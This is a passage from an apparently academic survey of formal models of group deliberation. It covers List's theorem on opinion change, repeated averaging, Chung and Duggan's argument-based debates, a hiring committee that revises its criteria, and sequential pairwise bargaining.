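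5. If the leader were someone else, the listener's own starting judgments would never matter, which minimal relevance forbids. The listener and the leader are the same person, so the listener's judgments do not change.

List's general proof has the same form. It splits $T$ into $n$ functions, one for each member. Each function is formally an aggregation rule, since it turns a whole profile into a single set of judgments. Dietrich and List, and also Dokow and Holzman, proved a relative of Arrow's theorem that implies such a rule must be a dictatorship. Each member therefore has an opinion leader, and minimal relevance implies that this leader is the member themselves.

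The theorem needs systematicity for an agenda this small. With independence alone, the judges could accept each of $p$, $q$ and "$p$ and $q$" if all three accepted it beforehand, and accept its negation otherwise. Their judgments would always be consistent, and they could change their minds. In the contract case, all three judges would end up rejecting all three propositions. Systematicity rules out this policy because accepting $p$ requires the support of all three judges, while accepting "not $p$" requires only one. For more tightly connected agendas, such as rankings of three or more options, independence is enough to prove the theorem.

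### Which condition a real discussion breaks

People do change their minds in discussions, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice. List examines the effect of dropping each one.

Without universal domain, the function only has to handle members who already have something in common. If the members can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all to the left or all to the right of its opponents, everyone can safely adopt the majority view on each proposition. They then share the median member's judgments. But people often discuss things because they do not have this much in common.

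Weakening the second condition, so that members may suspend judgment, helps even less. Each member then keeps only the judgments shared by everyone in a fixed group of peers that includes the member, so nobody ever comes to accept anything new. Dropping consensus preservation does little, because the theorem holds without it when the propositions are slightly more strongly connected. Dropping minimal relevance lets members copy an opinion leader other than themselves. That may be sensible when the leader is an expert on every proposition on the agenda, but it is hardly what deliberative theorists mean by discussion.

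This leaves systematicity and independence, and real discussions routinely violate both. When Southtown's third member points to the front page, his colleagues change their minds about whether the report is about their bridge, and therefore about whether to close it, although nobody has offered a new view on closing it. List calls this *holism*. Members revise connected judgments, and they can't in general do so one proposition at a time.

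*Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, by Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), helps illustrate the difference in the contract case. Members repeatedly announce their judgments, and each may step to another consistent set if it is closer, in total, to everyone else's. Suppose a step means changing one answer. Judge 2 accepts only $q$, and would have to change two answers, on $p$ and on liability, to agree with Judge 1. Changing either alone gives an inconsistent set. Giving up $q$ is consistent but brings Judge 2 no closer to the others overall. Judge 3 has the same problem, and Judge 1 has no consistent step at all, so no judge changes position.

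Now suppose that judges may change several answers at once when no consistent set lies in between, and that this counts as one step. Judges 2 and 3 both join Judge 1 in the first round, and the court unanimously finds the defendant liable. Letting the judges revise connected answers together makes agreement possible, but it doesn't give them a reason for the verdict. Judge 1's position prevails because it is one step from each colleague's, while the other two positions are two steps apart.

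### What holism costs, and what it leaves open

Members who revise connected judgments together can gain by lying. Suppose each judge adopts the majority view on $p$ and then on $q$, and works out liability from the two. If everyone is honest, all three conclude that the defendant is liable, which Judge 2 thinks is wrong. If Judge 2 pretends to reject $q$, only Judge 1 supports it, and everyone concludes that the defendant is not liable. List describes the same manoeuvre on a panel of climate experts. Under fairly permissive assumptions about what people want, the function prevents anyone from gaining by lying only if it satisfies independence and never counts extra support against a proposition. He therefore sees a basic trade-off between discussions that change nobody's mind and discussions that people can manipulate.

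The order in which the judges take up the questions also affects the result. If they start with liability and accept each majority view unless it conflicts with what they have already decided, they reject liability, accept $p$, and then have to reject $q$, although a majority accepted it. A chair who wants the defendant to win can therefore secure that result by putting liability first.

All of these procedures still use only the starting positions. In a formal sense, then, a rule can do what discussion does, since it can change people's positions and leave everyone consistent, but that doesn't mean it changes them for a good reason. List proposes a two-stage function to explain how discussion might lead people to single-peaked preferences. The group first finds the left-right line that fits the most members' rankings. Everyone whose ranking doesn't fit then switches to the nearest ranking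 that does.

The three voters who ranked coal, gas and wind in a cycle make a hard test. Each possible line fits two of the three voters, so the function needs a tie-breaker, and the tie-breaker picks the winner:

| Option in the middle of the line | Voter who has to change | Majority winner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Voter 3, to wind, gas, coal | Gas |
| Coal | Voter 2, to gas, coal, wind | Coal |
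| Wind | Voter 1, to coal, wind, gas | Wind |

The first row is the change in the earlier example, where it was prompted by the fact that gas is cleaner than coal. That fact is not in the three rankings. With several hundred participants a tie is unlikely, and the function might predict quite well how their positions change, though List leaves that question to future research. Even if it did, it would not include the reasons for those changes.

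### Voting provisionally and then checking

In their 2011 book on group agency, List and Philip Pettit describe a procedure that leaves room for such reasons. In their *straw-vote procedure*, a group takes a provisional vote on each proposition as it comes up and checks the result against the judgments it has already accepted. If there is a conflict, the members discuss how to restore consistency and then decide whether to give up the new judgment or one of the earlier ones it conflicts with.

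In the contract case, someone points out that the court's three provisional majority judgments can't all stand. Giving up any one of the three judgments would solve the problem, so the court has three possible repairs:

| Repair | Resulting judgments | Judge who held them at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Accept liability | $p$, $q$, liable | Judge 1 |
| Reject $p$ | not $p$, $q$, not liable | Judge 2 |
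| Reject $q$ | $p$, not $q$, not liable | Judge 3 |

If the judges vote on the repairs without further discussion, each repair gets one vote. Looking at second choices doesn't obviously help, because any two judges' original sets differ on exactly two answers. To break the tie, the judges have to look at something other than their existing verdicts, such as how good the evidence for the obligation is.

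The consistency check is mechanical, and a clerk could do it. The profile does not determine the choice of repair, because the same three starting sets can lead to any of the three results. The court could change this by agreeing always to keep its judgments on $p$ and $q$, but it would then be voting on the premises and would have nothing left to discuss. The procedure therefore combines aggregation and deliberation. It identifies what the judges need to discuss, but its weakness is that it gives no account of how they should discuss it, so a forceful speaker could settle the matter as easily as a good argument.

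### Repeated averaging

Another family of models replaces yes or no judgments with numbers. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that people in a group might repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. The weights express how much members respect one another's judgment. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed a similar model into a general theory of rational consensus, published as a book in 1981, and applied it to politics, ethics, science and language.

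Suppose three members estimate the probability that a bridge will need replacing within ten years. Members 1 and 3 each give half the weight to their own estimate and half to Member 2's. Member 2 gives half the weight to their own estimate and a quarter to each of the others.

| | Weights on Members 1, 2, 3 | Start | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
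| Member 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Member 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Member 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

Member 2's new opinion, for example, is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. Members 1 and 3 give each other no weight, but they influence each other through Member 2. After the first round, their distance from 0.45 halves with each further round. Two factions that gave each other no weight, directly or through anyone else, might never agree.

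If $x$ is the list of starting opinions and $M$ is the table of weights, the opinions after $t$ rounds are $M^t x$. When this settles on a consensus, the consensus is a single weighted average of the starting opinions:

$$c=\pi_1x_1+\pi_2x_2+\pi_3x_3,\qquad \text{where } \pi M=\pi \text{ and } \pi_1+\pi_2+\pi_3=1$$

In the example, $\pi$ is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The members could skip the discussion, give Member 2 a double vote and average their initial opinions once, and they would still get 0.45. So with fixed weights, the sequence of revisions is equivalent to a simple aggregation rule.

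This seems a good reason to deny that repeated averaging is deliberation, and the Southtown example provides another. Suppose the first two members are 90% sure that the report is about their bridge, and the third, who has read the front page, puts the chance at 10%. If each member gives all three opinions equal weight, they all arrive at about 63% after one round. The third member now thinks the report is probably about their bridge, despite what he read, and the other two still think so too, though they are probably wrong. In a real meeting he would show them the page. A modeller could represent this by having the others suddenly give his opinion nearly all the weight, but the page would be the reason for that change, and the model has no way to represent the page.

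Braaten (1987), in *Rational Consensual Procedure*, makes a related point in defence of Habermas. In Habermas's account of discussion, people can argue about the terms and standards of their own argument. Braaten argues that if weights of respect are meant to replace that stage, the procedure leaves out information the participants have, and they are not committed to accepting the average. If the weights are not meant to replace it, the fact that people have stopped arguing does not make it rational to average, since they could equally well regard the question as unresolved until they know more.

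A group with a deadline may not have that choice. Averaging may then be a sensible way to reach a decision, especially when members respect one another's experience but can't put the reasons for their estimates into words. Averaging can also represent deference to someone's judgment, as when people defer to a friend who knows the local restaurants. But it doesn't represent being convinced by someone's argument.

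### Arguments as rankings

In *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, Chung and Duggan (2020) model deliberation using a set of positions, meaning the options under discussion, and a set of arguments. For any two options $x$ and $y$, the set $p(x,y)$ contains the arguments that favour $x$ over $y$. No argument can favour both $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $x$. If an argument favours one option in every pair, without cycles such as $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, it amounts to a ranking of the options.

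Their example is a couple choosing a car:

| Argument | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Sedan | Minivan |

This is Condorcet's cycle with arguments in place of voters. The rankings aren't anybody's preferences, since both partners accept that the minivan is the cheapest, whichever car each wants.

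In a *myopic discussion*, there is always a current option, and a challenger replaces it whenever the argument being made at that point favours the challenger. Starting from the sports car, the couple might switch to the minivan and then the sedan on fuel economy, to the sports car and then the minivan on cost, and to the sedan and then the sports car on performance, after which the cycle can repeat. Chung and Duggan prove that such a discussion can settle only on an option that no argument counts against. Here there is an argument against every car, so the discussion never ends. It can even keep returning to a plainly bad choice. If the couple were also considering an older minivan, slightly worse than the new one on all three counts, it could still replace the sports car on fuel economy in every cycle.

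A *constructive discussion* adds a memory. Once somebody has used an argument to support one option, others may use the same argument only for an option that does better by it. Each argument can then only climb its own ranking, so with a finite number of options the discussion must end. It ends on an option that is best according to at least one argument. Which option that is can depend on where the couple start and the order in which the arguments come up. Suppose they start from the sedan each time:

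| First switch | Second switch | Third switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minivan, on cost | Sports car, on performance | Sedan, on fuel economy | Sedan |
| Sports car, on performance | Sedan, on fuel economy | Minivan, on cost | Minivan |
| Minivan, on cost | Sedan, on fuel economy | Sports car, on performance | Sports car |

After three switches, the couple have used each argument for the car it best supports. Nobody can make another move, so the last argument wins. Chung and Duggan acknowledge that this makes the result arbitrary, much as William Riker thought election results were.

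The remaining mode, *debate*, keeps the rule of constructive discussion, but two people with opposite preferences take turns choosing an option and an argument for it. Suppose the wife likes the sports car best and the minivan least, and the husband has the reverse order. If both play as well as possible, they end up with the sedan whichever car they start from.

Surprisingly, the wife begins by proposing the minivan because it is cheap. If she opened with the sports car's performance, she would use up her best argument. Her husband would then switch to the sedan for its fuel economy, and they would eventually settle on the minivan because cost would be the only argument left. For the same reason, her husband can't safely accept the minivan, so he proposes the sports car for its performance. Each has now used up the other's best argument while it could do no lasting harm, and she proposes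 the sedan on fuel economy, the only argument left.

Chung and Duggan prove that with an odd number of arguments, every debate ends on the same option, $x^*$. Some argument ranks $x^*$ first, fewer than half of the arguments have a favourite that the first player prefers to $x^*$, and the same is true for the second player. With an even number, the first player may have a slight advantage. They conclude that the results of debate are more legitimate than those of the other modes of deliberation, because the result is unique, is supported by an argument and is a compromise.

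By definition, $x^*$ is a median. If the options that each argument supports most are lined up in the order of the wife's preferences, the debate will end on the middle one. The arguments play the role of the voters in Duncan Black's median voter theorem. A rule can therefore fully stand in for this kind of debate, and pick the sedan before either person speaks, provided that its input includes the list of arguments as well as the two people's preferences.

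So it matters who draws up the list of arguments and how they count them. If the couple split cost into three arguments (price, insurance and repairs) and the minivan is cheapest on each, three of the five arguments now favour the minivan and it becomes the result, though nothing about the cars has changed. Chung and Duggan split an argument themselves in a footnote, dividing the effect of taxes on economic growth into one argument about incomes and profits and another about environmental and social costs. They have a good reason, since otherwise a single argument could support both sides. But the example suggests that people in a real debate would have a motive to argue about what counts as a separate argument, and the model does not cover that dispute.

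At the end of the debate, the wife still prefers the sports car and the husband still prefers the minivan, but they agree that neither has a move left. The debate is further from Cohen's ideal procedure than it may look, since the wife opens by recommending the car she likes least. Chung and Duggan reply that people who sincerely disagree about the common good still have to think about how best to use the reasons they share. That seems a fair description of politics, though it makes the debate more like a well-designed contest than a joint search for the right answer.

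Chung and Duggan also take the set of positions as given. In another footnote, they say that a different line of inquiry would ask where positions come from, perhaps by looking at people's incentives to develop new ones when doing so is costly. A couple who would both be happier joining a car-sharing scheme could not arrive at that idea by any of the three modes, however long they talked.

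## A worked case: a committee that discusses which criteria count

In Chung and Duggan's debates, nobody can object that an argument is irrelevant, because the list of arguments is part of the model. Members of real committees often disagree about which arguments are relevant. They may agree on every candidate's strengths and weaknesses but favour different candidates because they use different criteria.

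*Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology* (Baltag, Boddy and Smets, 2017) describes a hiring committee of this kind. John and Mary have applied for a post that combines philosophy and logic. Alan, a philosopher, can judge the candidates' references and philosophy but not their logic. Betty, a logician, can judge their references and logic. The scores, out of ten, are as follows.

| | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
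|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

Mary should get the job because the better candidate is the one with the higher total, and Alan and Betty together know enough to work this out. But Alan thinks logic is irrelevant to the appointment, and Betty thinks the same about philosophy. Baltag and colleagues assume that people take in only the information that bears on their own questions. So Alan learns nothing that matters to him when Betty explains that John's proofs are full of mistakes, and neither does Betty when Alan gives his views on philosophy. They can agree only on what they both knew at the start, that John has the better references, so John gets the job. Baltag and colleagues call this the "curse of the committee" and point out that it can affect perfectly rational people.

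The obvious remedy is for Alan or Betty to reconsider which criteria count. Baltag and colleagues keep each member's questions fixed and leave such changes for later work. Conradie and colleagues let the criteria change in the same story. They also argue that what each member knows is not essential to the story. Even if Alan and Betty both knew every score, the appointment would still depend on which criteria they ended up counting.

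### Eight criteria sets

Conradie and colleagues reduce the scores to 0 and 1. John now has (1, 1, 0) on references, philosophy and logic, and Mary has (0, 1, 1), so John's small lead in philosophy has become a tie. Instead of adding up the scores, they use a rule they call total dominance, under which a candidate wins by being at least as good as the other on every criterion that counts and better on at least one. Alan counts references and philosophy, and Betty counts references and logic.

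With three criteria and two possible scores, there are eight possible candidates, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). A criteria set sorts them into groups. If $w_y$ is the score of candidate $w$ on criterion $y$, the criteria set $Y$ corresponds to the relation

$$e_Y=\{(w,u) : w_y=u_y \text{ for every } y \in Y\}$$

This relation contains every pair of possible candidates who have the same scores on every criterion in $Y$. Someone who counts only those criteria sees no relevant difference between them. Alan's set sorts the eight candidates into four pairs. John is paired with (1, 1, 1), so Alan doesn't distinguish him from a candidate whose proofs are flawless. Adding criteria splits the groups further, from a single group when none count to eight separate candidates when all three do.

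Three criteria can form eight different sets.

| Criteria that count | John's scores | Mary's scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Tie |
| References | 1 | 0 | John |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Logic | 0 | 1 | Mary |
| References, philosophy (Alan's set) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | John |
| References, logic (Betty's set) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Nobody |
| Philosophy, logic | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Mary |
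| References, philosophy, logic | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Nobody |

"Nobody" means that neither candidate dominates, because each is better than the other at something. Philosophy never affects the result, because the candidates tie on it. John wins if references count and logic doesn't, and Mary wins if the reverse is true.

Alan and Betty could agree to count only the criteria they share. The only one is references, so John wins. Or they could pool their criteria, counting everything that either of them counts, and then nobody wins. Under total dominance, pooling can never settle a real dispute. A candidate who wins on the pooled criteria is at least as good as the other on each member's own criteria, so no member can have favoured the other candidate.

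Conradie and colleagues describe sharing and pooling as "more akin to voting procedures than to authentic deliberations". They write that deliberation is supposed to let alternatives emerge that a vote could not reach. Sharing and pooling are aggregation rules, but each returns a set of criteria that neither member held. One returns references alone, and the other returns all three criteria. So a procedure isn't deliberative just because it reaches a combination that nobody started with.

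### Replacing each other's criteria

To represent deliberation, Conradie and colleagues add a *substitution relation*, which specifies the criteria each member would accept in place of each criterion. Accepting a criterion in place of itself means being content to keep it. They work through two versions.

| Criterion to replace | Alan accepts (version 1) | Betty accepts (version 1) | Alan accepts (version 2) | Betty accepts (version 2) |
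|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | references | references | references, logic | references, philosophy |
| Philosophy | philosophy | references, logic | philosophy | philosophy |
| Logic | references, philosophy | logic | logic | logic |

In version 1, both members are stubborn. Each keeps their own criteria and would replace the other's speciality with any of them. In version 2, each keeps the other's speciality and is willing to let it replace references.

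Each member then rewrites the other's criteria set. Let $S_j(m)$ be the criteria that member $j$ would accept in place of $m$. In ordinary set notation, the result of member $j$ rewriting the set $Y$ is

$$T_j(Y)=\bigcap_{m\in Y}S_j(m)$$

which contains only the criteria that $j$ would accept in place of every criterion in $Y$. The committee pools the two rewritten sets.

- **Version 1.** Betty's set is references and logic. Alan would accept only references in place of references, and either references or philosophy in place of logic. References are the only criterion on both lists, so his rewritten version of her set is references alone. Betty turns Alan's set into references alone in the same way. The committee counts references, and John wins.
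- **Version 2.** Alan would accept references or logic in place of references, but only logic in place of logic. He therefore turns Betty's set into logic alone. Betty turns his into philosophy alone. The committee counts philosophy and logic, and Mary wins.

As with the three judges, the same starting positions lead to different results. The stubborn members of version 1 reach the same result they would have reached by counting the criteria they share.

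Conradie and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure, in which each member removes one criterion from the other's set and the committee pools the rest.

| | Betty strikes references | Betty strikes philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alan strikes references** | Philosophy, logic: Mary | References, logic: nobody |
| **Alan strikes logic** | References, philosophy: John | References: John |

If no possible result had produced a winner, the members would have gone on to strike two criteria each. Here one round is enough, but Mary wins only if both members strike the one criterion they both count.

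### What it takes for Mary to win

Mary wins on two of the eight criteria sets, and neither includes references. John's references are better than hers, so she cannot be at least as good as he is on every criterion in a set that includes them. Alan and Betty both count references. A rule that always keeps a criterion every member counts therefore cannot choose Mary, because it must return one of the four sets that include references, and on those sets either John wins or nobody does.

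Mary's victory is a counterexample to a proposition, as stated, in an earlier paper by four of the same five authors and two others. *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2022) calls it natural that a criterion both members consider relevant should still be relevant after they deliberate. This looks as harmless as Arrow's condition that the group should prefer what everyone prefers. According to the proposition, the criterion will remain relevant if the members are *coherent*, meaning that they would accept any criterion they count in place of itself. Alan and Betty are coherent in version 2, since both would accept references in place of references, but references drop out anyway.

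A rule that breaks the condition can choose Mary without any substitution relation. One such rule keeps only the criteria that exactly one member counts. Given Alan's and Betty's sets, it returns philosophy and logic. The rule would be absurd to adopt, because two members who agreed completely would be left with no criteria. But an aggregation rule can still reach this result, so if version 2 is more like deliberation than voting, the difference must lie in how the committee reaches it.

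The calculation does not support that reading very well, because neither member asks to drop references. Alan would have been content to leave them in Betty's set. They disappear because $T_j$ keeps only what a member would accept in place of every criterion in the other's set, and Alan would not accept references in place of logic. Conradie and colleagues also define an operation that keeps whatever a member would accept in place of at least one of the other's criteria, but they don't apply it to the committee. If they had, both versions would have returned all three criteria, and no candidate would have been chosen.

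The operation behaves oddly in other cases too. Suppose Alan and Betty both count teaching as well, and both are as stubborn as in version 1. Alan would accept only references in place of references and only teaching in place of teaching. He would accept no criterion in place of both, so his rewritten version of Betty's set is empty, and her version of his is empty for the same reason. The committee therefore ends up with no criteria when they agree on two, even though it kept the criterion when they agreed on only one.

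In their example, Boersma and colleagues in effect avoid this by replacing one criterion at a time. Two auditors are choosing which of a company's six financial accounts to use when sorting its twelve business processes into categories. Both count tax and revenue. The first also counts inventory, and the second also counts cost of sales. The first would replace cost of sales with "other expenses", and the second would accept either inventory or other expenses in place of inventory. Pooling the results gives them tax, revenue, inventory and other expenses, which keeps the accounts they shared and adds one that neither had counted. The choice matters to the audit because one of the twelve processes stands out as unusual with this set but not if inventory is left out.

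Replacing one criterion at a time is closer to how people negotiate over a list, but it would not give Mary the job in version 2. References would stay, because both members are willing to keep them, and the committee would count all three criteria again. For Mary to win this way, Alan and Betty would have to stop accepting references. A model of deliberation ought to explain how that change of mind could happen, but in this one it would just be a different entry in the table.

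### Persuasion or a trade

Two quite different conversations could lie behind version 2.

In one of them, Betty points out that John's supervisor has warmly recommended someone whose proofs are full of mistakes. The letters seem to be a poor guide to the candidates' work, which she and Alan can judge directly. Alan is convinced, so he stops relying on references and accepts that logic matters for a post that is partly in logic. Betty accepts that philosophy matters too. This is deliberation in Cohen's sense, since Betty has offered a reason that Alan can accept.

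In the other conversation, Alan says he will put up with logic if Betty will put up with philosophy. They then find they can't reach a decision while reference letters count, so they stop counting them. Neither has learned anything about whether the letters are a good guide. Richardson would call this a bare compromise.

The substitution relation could have the same entries in both cases, so the model does not distinguish them. Conradie and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the relation can be read as recording which criteria each member considers negotiable. That reading fits the second conversation better than the first. They also decline to judge outcomes as good or bad, whereas in the original story Mary is the better candidate. Without such a standard, the model gives no reason to think that the committee in version 2 has corrected a mistake.

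For this one appointment, though, the trade in version 2 is a bad deal for Alan. His own criteria favour John. He gives up references, on which John leads, and in return gets to count philosophy, on which the candidates tie. If he knew the scores and wanted John, he would refuse. The trade makes more sense if the members agree on criteria before they see the applications, or if they expect to make many appointments and Alan thinks philosophy will matter in later ones.

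Asking Alan and Betty whether they would still drop references if Mary had the better letters could show which conversation took place. If they had concluded that letters are a poor guide, they should say yes. If they dropped references only to break a deadlock, they might not, since Mary would then win on all three criteria and there would be no deadlock.

Sometimes there is a good reason to drop a criterion that everyone counts. In another variant that Conradie and colleagues consider, John's letters score two-thirds and Mary has none. They treat missing letters as better than terrible ones and worse than excellent ones, but not comparable with anything in between. No set of criteria that includes references then produces a winner, not even references alone, the only criterion Alan and Betty share. Mary is level with John on philosophy and ahead on logic, so she wins if the committee sets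 the letters aside. Alan and Betty could both accept dropping the letters because they don't help compare the two candidates, a reason that doesn't depend on which candidate either of them prefers.

In the main case, the criteria are harder to separate from the candidates. Anyone who has the table of eight sets can see that arguing against references amounts to arguing against John. A committee could guard against this by settling its criteria before reading any applications. But it would then lack the evidence in the applications, such as a glowing letter about faulty proofs, and that evidence changed Alan's mind in the first conversation.

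### When the scores add up

Mary needs the committee to drop references only because it requires total dominance. With the original scores out of ten and the original rule of adding them up, she wins on every set of criteria that includes logic. Pooling the criteria gives her the job by 24 to 20, with references still counted. Pooling, which Conradie and colleagues classify as something like voting, would then have lifted the curse of the committee.

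Mary's win on philosophy and logic also depends on the rounding. If the committee applied total dominance to the original scores, John would lead on philosophy by 10 to 8 and Mary would lead on logic, so neither would win on that pair of criteria. Mary would win only if logic were the sole criterion.

Conradie and colleagues examine addition in a second example, in which a couple, Alan and Betty, are choosing between two second-hand cars. Alan considers safety, fuel consumption and parking aids. Betty considers fuel consumption, boot space and top speed.

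| | Safety | Fuel | Parking aids | Boot space | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alan prefers Car 1 by two criteria to one, and Betty prefers Car 2 by the same margin. Car 2 wins if they use only the criterion they share, fuel consumption, but Car 1 wins by 3 to 2 if they pool all their criteria. In this case, agreeing on how to combine the criteria amounts to agreeing on whose car to buy. If they pool, they must also decide whether to count fuel consumption once or twice, since both of them care about it. The 3 to 2 result counts it once, and counting it twice would produce a 3 to 3 tie.

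The couple can also compromise by agreeing on new questions instead of a list of criteria. In Conradie and colleagues' version, Betty and Alan agree to ask whether a car does well on at least one of Betty's criteria, and whether it does well on none, one or more than one of Alan's. Both cars pass Betty's test. Car 1 does well on two of Alan's criteria and Car 2 on only one, so Car 1 wins. Neither began with these questions, which are less precise than their original ones. Alan gets his car because Betty's question has lost more detail than his.

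### What a form could collect

If sharing and pooling are too much like voting, so is the substitution procedure. Alan and Betty could each fill in a form with twelve yes-or-no questions, three about which criteria they count and nine about which they would accept in place of which. A clerk could then work out the winner without the two of them ever meeting. The problem is that people can supply all the procedure's inputs without having the discussion, not that the procedure is a function.

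A defender could reply that members would fill in the form after talking, and that talking made Alan willing to accept logic in place of references. That is a reasonable way to use the model, but it means that the deliberation happens before the model begins, and that members then vote with an unusually detailed ballot. The ballot may still be worth having, because it lets members say how far they are prepared to move, which their criteria sets alone do not show.

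The framework can record which members influence which others, and this is the one feature that might represent the talking itself. Conradie and colleagues state a condition under which, if Betty influences Alan, he accepts every substitution that she accepts. But this only represents imitation. Alan would accept the same substitutions whether Betty had shown him a faulty proof or he simply admired her, because the model has no way to represent the proof.

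Conradie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered strategy, and suggest a game-theoretic version as future work. Accounting for strategy would probably change their results. In the procedure where each member strikes a criterion, Alan can guarantee that John wins by striking logic, whatever Betty does. Mary wins only if Alan passes up this guaranteed win for John, whom he prefers. Members can also manipulate the form. Suppose Betty answers as in version 2, and Alan claims that he would accept only references in place of anything else. He turns her set into references alone, she turns his into philosophy alone, and John wins on the two criteria that Alan wanted.

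The case shows that if a committee always keeps the criteria that all its members count, it can't reach some results, possibly including ones its members would endorse after talking. This is because discussion can lead people to give up a view they all share, while a rule that respects unanimity always keeps that view.

But the table of eight sets already contained every outcome the committee could reach, just as the company's six accounts already included the audit team's new one. Conradie and colleagues want alternatives to emerge from deliberation, but in the hiring case only the combination emerges. John and Mary are the only candidates throughout, so the closed-agenda argument applies here as it does to any fixed list of options.

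The eight possible candidates can be sorted into groups in 4,140 ways, but the hiring case uses only the eight that correspond to criteria sets. One of the other groupings separates candidates who are good at both philosophy and logic from everyone else. It corresponds to a question that a philosopher and a logician might well come to ask together, whether a candidate has good philosophical ideas and the logic to back them up. Mary does, but John doesn't. Alan and Betty could not express this question by listing criteria, but a modeller who knew only their three original criteria could have written it down before they met.

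## Models in which a group finds options that were not on the ballot

A *latent option* is one that no member of the group has proposed yet, but that lies in a space somebody could describe in advance. Alan and Betty's joint question was a latent option. Other examples are a sum of money between two amounts that people have suggested and a paragraph that nobody has written. The closed-agenda argument was that a rule for an agenda $X$ never returns an option outside $X$. Latent options suggest a reply, which is to let $X$ be the whole space.

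A ballot can't list every point in a large space of options, and members can't rank them all, so the group needs a way to search. Computer scientists and economists have proposed several search methods. In all of them, members' preferences over the whole space stay the same throughout.

### Bargaining in pairs

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) begins with a university administrator who has millions of dollars to spend on her campus. If she asks students what they want most, they may say a new gym, a new library or a new student centre. A vote on these three could miss the best plan. Students who talked to each other might suggest replacing the gym equipment, remodelling the dining facilities and putting some money into scholarships.

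Large groups find it hard to negotiate, so the proposed procedure involves only two people at a time:

1. Some member's favourite option serves as the first fallback.
2. Two members, drawn at random, look for an option they both accept. If they fail, the fallback stands.
3. The outcome becomes the fallback for the next pair, drawn at random from the whole group again.
4. After a set number of rounds, the latest outcome is the group's decision.

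To predict what a pair will agree on, Fain and colleagues use a standard theory of bargaining that John Nash developed. Each member has a favourite point in the space and likes options less the further they are from it. Let $p_u$ and $p_v$ be the two favourites, $a$ the fallback and $d$ the distance between two points. The pair choose the option $o$ that maximises the product of their gains,

$$\big(d(p_u,a)-d(p_u,o)\big)\times\big(d(p_v,a)-d(p_v,o)\big)$$

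and neither accepts an option worse than the fallback.

Suppose a plan consists of two whole numbers, the millions to spend on the gym and on the library, and the distance between two plans is the total number of millions by which they differ. Una's favourite is (1, 7), Victor's is (4, 2), and the fallback is (9, 5), the plan the last pair agreed on. The fallback is 10 away from Una's favourite and 8 away from Victor's. They agree on (4, 5), which is 5 away from Una's favourite and 3 away from Victor's. Each gains 5, so the product of their gains is 25, the highest any plan can give. The plans (3, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 2) also give 25, but in the model, a pair breaks such ties by choosing the plan closest to the fallback.

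Nobody had proposed (4, 5). Its first number is the median of 1, 4 and 9, and its second is the median of 2, 5 and 7. Fain and colleagues prove that bargaining always gives a median of this kind if the space is a *median graph*, a network in which, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. Grids, lines, trees and lists of yes-or-no decisions are examples.

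But a middle value is always one of the three values it comes from, so on a grid every number in the final plan comes from some member's favourite plan. If dining were a third item in the budget and nobody's favourite plan spent anything on it, the final plan would not either. On a grid, the procedure can combine parts of different favourites in a new way, but students who wanted only a gym, a library or a student centre could not use it to reach the dining facilities and scholarships of the opening example. A space with another shape might allow this, provided the modeller had included such a plan.

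### What a compromise is worth

To measure the quality of a result, Fain and colleagues use its *distortion*. This is the total distance from members' favourites to the chosen option $a$, divided by the smallest total that any option $a^*$ could achieve:

$$\text{distortion}(a)=\frac{\sum_i d(p_i,a)}{\sum_i d(p_i,a^*)}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. With a distortion of 2, members are on average twice as far from the decision as they needed to be.

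On any median graph, the expected distortion after $t$ rounds is at most $1.208+6/2^t$. It falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which require at most 20 people regardless of population size.

An example with a single yes-or-no item shows where the number 1.208 comes from. Suppose 30% of members want the item. It enters the plan whenever both members of a pair want it, leaves whenever neither does, and stays as it was if they disagree. In the long run, the plan includes it with probability $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.7^2)$, or about 16%. On average, about 36% of members then disagree with the plan about this item, compared with 30% if the plan always left it out. The ratio of these shares is about 1.21, and no other level of support makes it noticeably higher.

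A group may do much worse if it can only choose some member's favourite. Suppose 100 members each want a different project, any two projects are 2 apart, and one shared plan is at distance 1 from everyone. Choosing any member's project gives a total distance of 198, compared with 100 for the shared plan. The distortion is 1.98, and it approaches 2 as the group grows. A closed agenda that limits a group to its members' first ideas can therefore nearly double their average distance from the result.

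Fain and colleagues prove two other results for median graphs. If the first fallback is some member's favourite, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other option would be better for one member and at least as good for everyone else. In a version where the two members report their favourites and a platform calculates the median, nobody can gain by lying as long as the others are honest.

In that version, members don't have to talk. They could send their favourites to a clerk, who would draw the pairs and work out every round. So a rule can, without any deliberation, return an option that nobody had proposed, which answers the closed-agenda argument for spaces of this kind.

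The guarantees are weaker in other spaces, where the distortion can approach 3. In the worst case, every pair of members has its own option, which the two like very slightly better than the shared plan and everyone else dislikes. Each pair settles on that option, and the group ends up about three times as far from the result as it needed to be.

### When groups do better with a shorter list

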